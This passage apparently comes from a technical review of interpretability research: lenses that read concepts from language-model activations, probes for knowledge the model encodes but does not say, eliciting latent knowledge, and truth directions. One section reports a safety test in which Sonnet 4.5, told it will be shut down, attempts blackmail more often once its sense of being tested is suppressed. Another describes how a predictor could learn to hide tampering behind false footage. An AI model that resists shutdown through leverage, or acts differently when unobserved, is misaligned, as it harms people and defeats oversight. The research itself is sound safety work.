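To test how much depends on the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a given text were nearly unaffected. Performance on translation, summarising, trivia and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, as one would expect if written steps can replace those in the J-space.

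Gurnee and colleagues describe the spared tasks as automatic and the impaired ones as flexible. The distinction fits the line-wrapping result, but they admit that they cannot predict which group a new task will belong to. They also suggest defining "automatic" for a language model as independent of the J-space, which would make it true by definition that the spared tasks are automatic. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), goes further and states that without its J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This oversimplifies the results, because performance fell on trivia but not on picking the odd one out.

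### Judgements that do not reach the text

The lens also finds assessments that the model has not written down. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The readout included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything, and "leverage" as the model read about the affair. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the lens vectors of 28 tokens such as "fictional", "simulation" and "mock". After the removal, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

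Nanda is cautious about this result because removing those vectors may only stop the model from writing words like "test", and what it writes affects its later behaviour. He still expects some genuine effect, since without the edit the model didn't blackmail anyone even in the runs where it didn't mention a test.

Training influences which assessments appear in the readout. When a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear while the finished model is still reading the message. Anthropic found that before the same model was trained as an assistant, these words appeared only once the reply had begun.

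However, a single readout is weak evidence of what the model thinks about a situation. In tests where the model copied out an unrelated sentence, mentioning a topic anywhere in the prompt made it appear in the readout on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. A readout of "fraud" could therefore mean that the model suspects fraud, or only that the word was in the prompt. Nanda recommends using the lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them, and he expects many false positives.

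### Empty early layers, or unreadable ones

The readouts make sense only in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth. In earlier layers, the lens's scores look much like noise. Within the band, a few tokens stand out and often stay at the top across several neighbouring positions. In later layers, the readout shifts to the model's prediction of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the band a workspace, after global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it widely.

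They are unsure whether the layers below the band lack verbalizable content or hold it in a form that the lens cannot read. The second possibility is serious because the lens relates each layer to the final one, and a linear approximation may become poor across that many layers. In the early layers, the lens vectors also crowd into a small part of the activation space, so they can't separate many concepts. Li and Subramani's probes recovered the dictionary forms of words best in the earliest layers, so those layers clearly hold a good deal of information, whether or not the model could report it.

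One experiment tests the lower boundary without the lens. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and put the mixture into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model's processing evidently changes at that depth, but the experiment can't show whether earlier layers contain concepts that the model could name.

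### Results on other models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's models, so replications matter. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, from only 25 passages. Nanda concludes that they replicated the core claims, but the individual results are mixed.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
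| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Bands of layers | Present, but less distinct |
| Concepts behind multilingual prompts and misspelt words | Replicated |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-hop result is the most troubling, because Anthropic's main argument against the suspicion that "France" works only because it resembles "Paris" was that the intermediate swap took effect earlier. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly a general French component plus one for capital cities, a model can add the two without taking an intermediate step. He thinks the rhyme and arithmetic results may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. These explanations are plausible but untested, so for now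 the evidence that intermediate concepts in the J-space drive multi-step reasoning comes mainly from Claude.

The same team also found that some Chinese phrases that are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, including "什么意思" ("what meaning"), appeared in the readout after ambiguous text such as puns, crossword clues and lines that might or might not be verse. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun or keep up a rhyme, but removing them had little effect. The team had also selected the prompts because the tokens were prominent in their readouts. If the finding holds up, the J-space may contain words for what the model is about to work out as well as for its results.

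In an informal test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers tested in the 124-million-parameter version and at 22 of 23 in the 355-million-parameter version. Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text didn't change the outcome for the smaller version. Next-token prediction is a poor test of whether the method serves its purpose, because the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token. Its failure to predict words up to five positions further ahead is a more serious problem, since it averages over later positions in order to capture such words. But the test didn't look for intermediate concepts, GPT-2 suits the logit lens unusually well, and models this small can do very little reasoning between input and output. The result is a good reason not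 to assume that the lens works on every model, but it is weak evidence about the J-space of large models.

### Concepts longer than one token

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can return only single tokens. In the blackmail scenario it returns "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. It also returns an unordered list, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" may all appear without showing how the model relates them.

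Gurnee and colleagues offer two extensions. Their template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 words. For each word $w$, Claude writes passages that lead up to it without using it, and the researchers average the model's activations at the point where the word would come next:

$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

Here $\mu_w$ is the average for the word, $\mu$ the average for all words, $\Sigma$ their covariance, and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The direction separates contexts in which the model is about to say $w$ from other contexts. The method works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens gets much worse as words get longer. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But because the method relies on correlation, it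 sometimes jumps to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

The oracle lens needs no list because it trains one model to propose short phrases and another to turn them into directions. Training rewards phrases whose directions add up to something close to the original activation. On the blackmail emails, the lens returned "blackmail him by revealing". It accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations after they were rescaled to even out their directions, but training the two extra models takes far more compute.

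*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) introduces a method that needs less compute, called the Concept Lens. It takes promising first tokens from an existing lens, such as "black", and has the model complete them with the original prompt in view, which might yield "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed text that contains an instruction to remember the concept, followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. The method uses the activations over that sentence to get a direction for the candidate, then compares this direction with the activation under study.

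They tested it on five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 questions with hidden multi-token concepts. The right concept reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases when the first tokens came from the Jacobian lens, and in 54.5% when they came from R-lens, another recent lens that reads single tokens. The figure for the template lens was 21.7%. Most failures occurred because the right concept was not among the candidates. When the researchers added it by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model.

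Only the comparison with the original activation tests what the layer holds, because the model proposes the candidates with access to the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the model completed the concept 89.9% of the time. Gong and colleagues illustrate this with two similar puzzles, one of which contradicts itself. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. The lens returned "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the other, which the model's answer had left out.

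## Measuring the gap between what a model encodes and what it says

A lens can reveal information that a model leaves out of its answer, like the contradiction in the second puzzle, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens. Measuring that requires a test that scores the activations and the output in the same way. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a test for factual knowledge.

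### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows. The model may answer differently when the wording of the question changes, and a right answer may be a lucky guess. Gekhman and colleagues therefore look at how a model ranks many candidate answers. For a question $q$, they take a set $A$ of correct answers, including different ways of writing the same name, and a set $B$ of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ uses the model to give each candidate a number. Knowledge is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

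$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,b)\big]$$

The last term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. Random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5.

External scoring methods can use only the probabilities that the model gives to output tokens, while internal ones can also use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method $T$ has a higher average $K$ than every method in the set $\mathcal{E}$ of external ones:

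$$\overline{K}(T)>\max_{S\in\mathcal{E}}\overline{K}(S)+\Delta$$

The margin $\Delta$ rules out differences that could be due to chance.

Gekhman and colleagues used three external methods. The simplest is the probability that the model writes the candidate, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is low for long names, so the second method takes its $n$th root, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For the third, P(True), the researchers ask the model in a new prompt whether the candidate is correct and take the probability of an affirmative answer. The internal method is a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and candidate together.

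One example is a question put to Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
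| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong candidates make eight pairs. When candidates are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" beats every wrong candidate except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats none, so 3/8 of the pairs are ranked correctly. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers the score to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" beats three wrong candidates and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" beats two, for a score of 5/8. The probe ranks every pair correctly, so its advantage over the best external method is 3/8.

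A $K$ of 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge, means only that the probe scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. The probe gives "Volvo" an 8% chance of being correct and "Volvo Buses" 47%. With a cutoff of 50%, it would reject all six candidates.

### Right answers that never came up in 1,000 attempts

The full study covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions about spouses, book authors, product manufacturers and musicians' record labels. The researchers chose these topics because the answers are hard to guess and fairly unambiguous, whereas a birthplace could be a city or a country. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and used another language model to compare them with a reference answer from Wikidata. For 64% of questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the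 candidates.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They did this because a probe trained on all of a model's right and wrong answers might only learn to recognise questions the model can answer. They also removed overlaps between the training and test questions so the probe could not simply memorise the facts.

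For every model and topic, the probe ranked the candidates better than any of the three external methods. Its average $K$ was 40% higher than the best external method's, and the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These are relative differences, so an increase from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% after excluding questions where the model had produced the right answer in other words or gave the reference answer a probability of 1% or more. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

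Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the published counts for the spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question. It is harder to rule out that the probe favours names written in a certain style, because the reference answers come from a database and the correct answers in the probe's training set all matched that database's wording. One could test this by adding reference answers from other questions as wrong candidates and checking how often the probe ranks them first.

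Choosing the answer that the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised the average share of correct answers modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the reference answers missing from the samples, the share rose to 32.0%, so some errors occur because the model never generates an answer that the probe would have picked.

### Checking an answer is easier than producing it

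P(True) was the best external method for every model and topic. A model can recognise a name that it fails to retrieve. To write "Volvo Buses", it has to give each token a high enough probability in turn, while "BMW" and other ways of writing "Volvo" take up some of the probability. To check the answer, it only has to choose between two options, and the name is already in the prompt. Its layers can process the name together with the question from the start, just as writing down "John Lennon" makes the bridge entity available to the first layer.

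The probe has the same advantage, because it also reads activations computed with the candidate answer in the input. Comparing the probe with the probability of writing an answer therefore mixes the difference between checking and producing an answer with the difference between activations and output. P(True) is the fairer comparison because it leaves only the second. Llama's small gap comes from this comparison, since the other two external methods were much further behind the probe.

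### Earlier probes for errors

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) grew out of work on detecting a model's mistakes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes to predict whether an answer was correct, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten datasets. How well the probes worked depended heavily on which token's activation they used. In a sentence such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best place to probe is the end of "Hartford". For Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.85 there and 0.71 at the last token of the response. The best output-based method in their main comparison reached 0.75.

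These figures compare answers to different questions, so a probe can do well just by recognising which questions are easy for the model. A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already reached an AUROC of 0.76. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by comparing only answers to the same question.

Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues comes closer to that design. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions. The first column uses the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

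| Pattern in the 30 samples | Most probable tokens | Random sample | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 63 | 64 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly correct | 88 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly one wrong answer, correct at least once | 11 | 15 | 0 | 53 |
| A correct and a wrong answer about equally often | 32 | 45 | 50 | 78 |

One question was which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once, and the probe picked the correct answer, "Blaenavon". The third row shows the probe at its best because it includes only questions on which the model's most frequent answer is wrong. When the model was mostly correct, following the probe was 10 points worse than taking the most frequent answer. For the version of Mistral 7B not trained as an assistant, the probe scored 62% on trivia overall, slightly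 below the 63% for the model's usual answer.

Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one dataset rarely outperformed the best output-based method on another, unless the two tasks needed similar skills.

### Does the larger predictor read the answer or work it out?

A more flexible reader can extract more from the activations, but its score is weaker evidence of what the model knows. In *InnerThoughts*, Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions and trained a small neural network to predict the right option from the activations of all 80 layers at the last token. They also trained networks on the last layer alone and on the scores the model gives to the answer letters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of their six benchmarks.

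| Benchmark | Model's own answer | Network on letter scores | Network on last layer | Network on all layers | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 36.5 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 82.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 87.2 | 95.5 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 64.3 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 73.9 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 75.0 |

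The second column is a control in which the letter scores get the same kind of training on labels as the activations. This retraining added less than one point on every benchmark in the table, so a simple bias towards certain letters can't explain the gains from the activations. On algebra, the last layer alone gave about two thirds of the improvement, so the information was still present when the model answered, but the letter scores didn't contain it.

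That information may not have been the answer itself. Chételat and colleagues suggest that their network may help by learning skills that the model lacks, and it had 68,226 algebra questions to learn from. The network may solve part of the problem itself, starting from useful intermediate results. On MMLU, which relies more on factual knowledge, the improvement was only 0.2 points.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) found a similar gap with smaller probes. They trained two linear probes on the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The first was somewhat more accurate than the model's own answers on all their benchmarks, and the second was often more than 90% accurate.

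### A model that always says yes

Researchers fit a probe to correct labels but usually use the model's output without adjusting it. Part of the gap may therefore reflect poor calibration, where the output's scores rank examples well but the threshold between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this explanation in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, using a case where the gap looks as large as possible.

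Researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed from them. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The arguments had 30 different logical structures, and the researchers always tested the probe on a structure that was missing from its training data. The probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 but reached about 0.95 by layer 16.

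When the model has to choose between two tokens, its answer depends on a single number, the margin between their scores:

$$m(x)=(w_{\text{YES}}-w_{\text{NO}})^\top\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L)$$

Here $w_{\text{YES}}$ and $w_{\text{NO}}$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding. The model answers "YES" if $m(x)$ is above zero. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. Both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones, but the model answers "YES" to all four. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would make every answer correct.

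The real margins had a similar problem. Ranking the conclusions by margin gave an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe, but the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold on 29 of the logical structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Centring the margins on their median worked equally well and needed no labels, although it assumes that half the conclusions are valid.

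Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero, accuracy rose to about 82%, and the order of the trials stayed largely the same. The examples therefore mostly taught the model where to set its decision threshold. The offset was already 2.6 standard deviations before the model was trained as an assistant, so training on human preferences did not create it.

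### Whether the probe needs the premises

A probe could score highly here without detecting logical validity if invalid conclusions tend to sound odd on their own. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises from the prompt and training a probe on the resulting activations. As a second control, they replaced the premises with those of another argument. These controls differ from a selectivity test because they keep the task and the type of probe fixed and change the model's input.

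| Type of conclusion | Correct premises | Shuffled premises | No premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.962 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| Same words with the roles swapped | 0.915 | – | 0.592 |

Much of the probe's success comes from the conclusion alone. For invalid conclusions made by adding a negation, the probe scored 0.933 without any premises. But when the valid and invalid conclusions used the same words in different roles, the probe scored 0.32 higher with the premises than without them, which is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises. This evidence comes from only 46 conclusions, a small part of the test.

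The Volvo question shows why factual tests need a similar control. Ranking candidates by whether they share a word with the question would also get all eight pairs right, because both correct answers contain "Volvo" and none of the wrong ones do. The probe may not have used such a rule, and spouses' first names, for example, would offer no such clue. But a baseline given only the wording of the question and the candidate would show how much of the 40% gap depends on such cues.

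Villuri and colleagues also found that probes can be unnecessary when a model writes its own conclusions. Ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking, compared with 0.818 for the activations of a 4-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to detect from the text. This is a good reason to compare probes with a text-only baseline, but it doesn't account for the earlier results, because the form of a short factual answer reveals much less about whether it is correct.

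### Which gaps survive

Moving the threshold changes a model's accuracy but not its AUROC, which depends only on the ranking. The difference in AUROC between the probe and the margin therefore measures the gap that remains wherever the threshold is set.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
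| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Remaining gap | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The gap remains clear in the smallest model and is barely distinguishable from zero in the other two. The largest model's free answers were worse because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

A larger gap remained in a task about movement on a grid, where the model had to judge whether a sequence of moves ended at a given position. The positions alone gave no clue to the answer, and a probe without the moves scored exactly 0.5. With two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the smallest model's margin and 0.704 for the probe. With four to six moves, both were close to chance (0.538 and 0.581). The probe's advantage was greatest when the model could do part of the task, and it mostly disappeared when the activations held little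 information about the answer.

Recalibration can also fail because the output ranks the answers in the wrong order. When Villuri and colleagues asked for arbitrary letters instead of "YES" and "NO", the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. The output still contained the verdict, but with the labels reversed, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

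Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. That is well supported for their logic task, but it doesn't follow for the factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the scores of two letters, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect:

$$P(\text{True})=\sigma(s_A-s_B)$$

This is a margin passed through a function that preserves order. Adding a constant to every margin would leave the ranking, and therefore $K$, unchanged, so a misplaced threshold cannot explain any of the 40% gap.

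Other faults in the output could still make the gap look larger than it is. The reversed rankings suggest that letters may be a poor way to ask for a verdict, so P(True) might do better with words. The definition also requires the probe to beat every external method, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three and trained none of them on labels. A classifier that combines the output probabilities, trained on the same 2,000 questions as the probe, would be a stronger comparison. The measured gap could also be too small, since a better internal method than a linear probe might widen it. Both studies used models of at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how large the gap is in today's leading models.

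Researchers could also check whether the facts appear in the training data, which studies of this gap rarely do, according to *LUMOS* (2026). If the data stated that Volvo Buses makes the B58, a correct ranking could reflect a stored fact that the model failed to retrieve. If the data contained nothing of the kind, the probe would have to be detecting an inference from the names.

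## Searching for a direction that marks what the model takes to be true

Most of the probes described so far learned from labels that came from people or from a database that people compiled. This is harmless for facts anyone can look up, such as which company manufactured a bus, but it becomes a problem when the model knows something that the people labelling the data do not. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond.

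The system contains a predictor that uses camera footage and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate best. Some actions might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, so that the footage looks fine although the diamond is gone. The predictor presumably has to represent the tampering to predict such footage correctly. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

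People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether the diamond's position is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe, but the training data contains no reliable labels for such cases. Labelling mistakes favour the simulator, because it reproduces them and so fits the data better than the translator.

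A language model learns from human writing and may already have a direction that represents what most people would say about a statement. A linear probe is far too simple to work out what a person would conclude, but it could find that direction instead of one that marks truth. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help tell the two directions apart, since they would classify statements differently only where people are mistaken or don't know.

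### Contrast-consistent search

One response is to search without labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) look for a direction consistent with the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps.

1. Turn each yes-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$).
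2. Run the model on both and save the activation $\phi(x)$ at the last token.
3. Subtract from each activation the average over all statements with the same ending. This normalisation gives $\tilde\phi(x)$ and removes the general difference between "Yes" and "No", which would otherwise be the easiest difference to find.
4. Fit a linear probe, $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x)+b)$, to minimise the following loss over $n$ pairs.

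$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\underbrace{\big[p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}}+\underbrace{\min\{p(x_i^+),\,p(x_i^-)\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}\Big)$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the confidence term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. To answer a question, the method averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ and checks whether the result is above 0.5.

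In a made-up example with two numbers per activation, the first number depends on the ending and the second on whether the statement is true. The probe has weights $(0, 3)$ and $b=0$.

| Statement | Activation | After normalisation | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (4, 3) | (0, 1) | 0.95 |
| Are cats mammals? No | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.05 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (4, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.05 |
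| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (0, 3) | (0, 1) | 0.95 |

Both pairs have a consistency loss of zero and a confidence loss of $0.047^2\approx0.002$, whereas a probe with zero weights would have a loss of 0.25. Reversing the weights to $(0,-3)$ gives the same loss and the opposite answers, so the method sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate on the test set, although they describe a way to identify the true group without labels, using conjunctions.

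Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own zero-shot answers (given without worked examples in the prompt) averaged 62.8%, or 67.2% after the researchers adjusted the threshold so that both answers came up equally often. About half of CCS's gain over the raw answers therefore comes from this recalibration, which Villuri and colleagues later also found very effective. A linear probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of what such a probe could find.

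In a test more relevant to latent knowledge, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the calibrated accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result resembles the finding by Halawi and colleagues that middle layers resist false examples, but it comes from a single model, because the wrong answers had little effect on most of the others.

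### Other properties that satisfy the same loss

CCS assumes that few properties other than truth are consistent across negation. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that countless others are. Let $h(q)$ be any property that is 0 or 1 for each question $q$, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p(x^+)=h(q)$ and $p(x^-)=1-h(q)$ has a consistency loss of zero, because the two outputs add up to one, and a confidence loss of zero, because one of them is always zero. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth, although the proof doesn't show that a linear probe can express every such property or that training will find it.

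The property the probe finds then depends largely on what is most prominent in the activations. Suppose the normalised activations in the example above had a third number, 2 for statements that match the opinion of someone called Alice and −2 for the rest. A weight of 3 on that number would give a confidence loss of about 0.000006, far below the 0.002 for truth, so the probe with the lower loss would classify statements by Alice's opinion.

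Farquhar and colleagues confirmed this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using film reviews. They first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead distinguished the two added words perfectly. Since both statements in a pair contain the same added word, a linear probe could do this only if the activations also encode how the word combines with the label.

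A more realistic prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of each review. CCS then picked out Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, as did two simpler methods that look for the main pattern in the activations without a consistency loss. The review's sentiment was still visible in the activations, but less prominent. In an instruction-tuned version of another model, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times. A method for finding knowledge has to distinguish what the model holds from what it expects a character to say, even when, as in this prompt, the character's opinion may be the best prediction of the next word.

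Normalisation removes one distraction, the difference between "Yes" and "No", but *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS then implicitly assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The confidence term in the loss also penalises a probability of 0.5 even when a model should have no view, as in Herrmann and Levinstein's example of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) propose a probe with more than two classes, so that it doesn't have to label every statement "true" or "false".

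### Why "not" can reverse a truth probe

Other researchers kept the labels and asked how widely a truth probe would generalise. Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks in 2023 to classify statements as true or false from a model's activations. In the same year, Marks and Tegmark found that a linear direction was enough. One of their methods subtracts the average activation of false statements from that of true ones:

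$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), this direction classified statements less well than logistic regression in Llama-2-7B but about equally well in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses the same idea to choose between answers, computing the direction from only fifty labelled examples.

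A direction that works on one collection of statements may still not mark truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none such as "Penguins cannot fly". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) reports that adding negations to a set of common facts lowered the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences. CCS was also fragile under negation. The shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, identifies the model as LLaMA 30b.

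In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered the explanation that two directions separate true from false statements. The general direction works for every statement, while the polarity direction works for affirmative statements but gives the opposite result for negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) describes and retests this explanation. The values below are illustrative.

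| Statement | True? | General direction | Polarity direction | 0.3 × general + 0.7 × polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Paris is in Australia | No | −1 | −1 | −1.0 |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | 1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The two directions give the same values for the first two statements, so a probe trained only on those may learn any mixture of the two. The mixture in the last column misclassifies both negated statements. Training on affirmative and negated statements together makes the probe more likely to learn the general direction, because only that direction fits all four. The polarity value is 1 whenever the city is in the named country, with or without "not". In sentences like these, the polarity direction could therefore just reflect that the model associates Paris with France.

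Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the general and polarity directions changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4. But in layers 4 to 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to zero, meaning that it almost always scored false statements above true ones. At layer 7 the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and the same probe also worked on negated statements. The two-dimensional picture therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing, which first matches the names and then takes account of "not".

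### How far one truth direction reaches

Even a direction that works on negated statements may not work on statements that require several steps of reasoning. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these sentences reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the activations contained a usable signal. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which only require comparing two facts, reached only 0.57 on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

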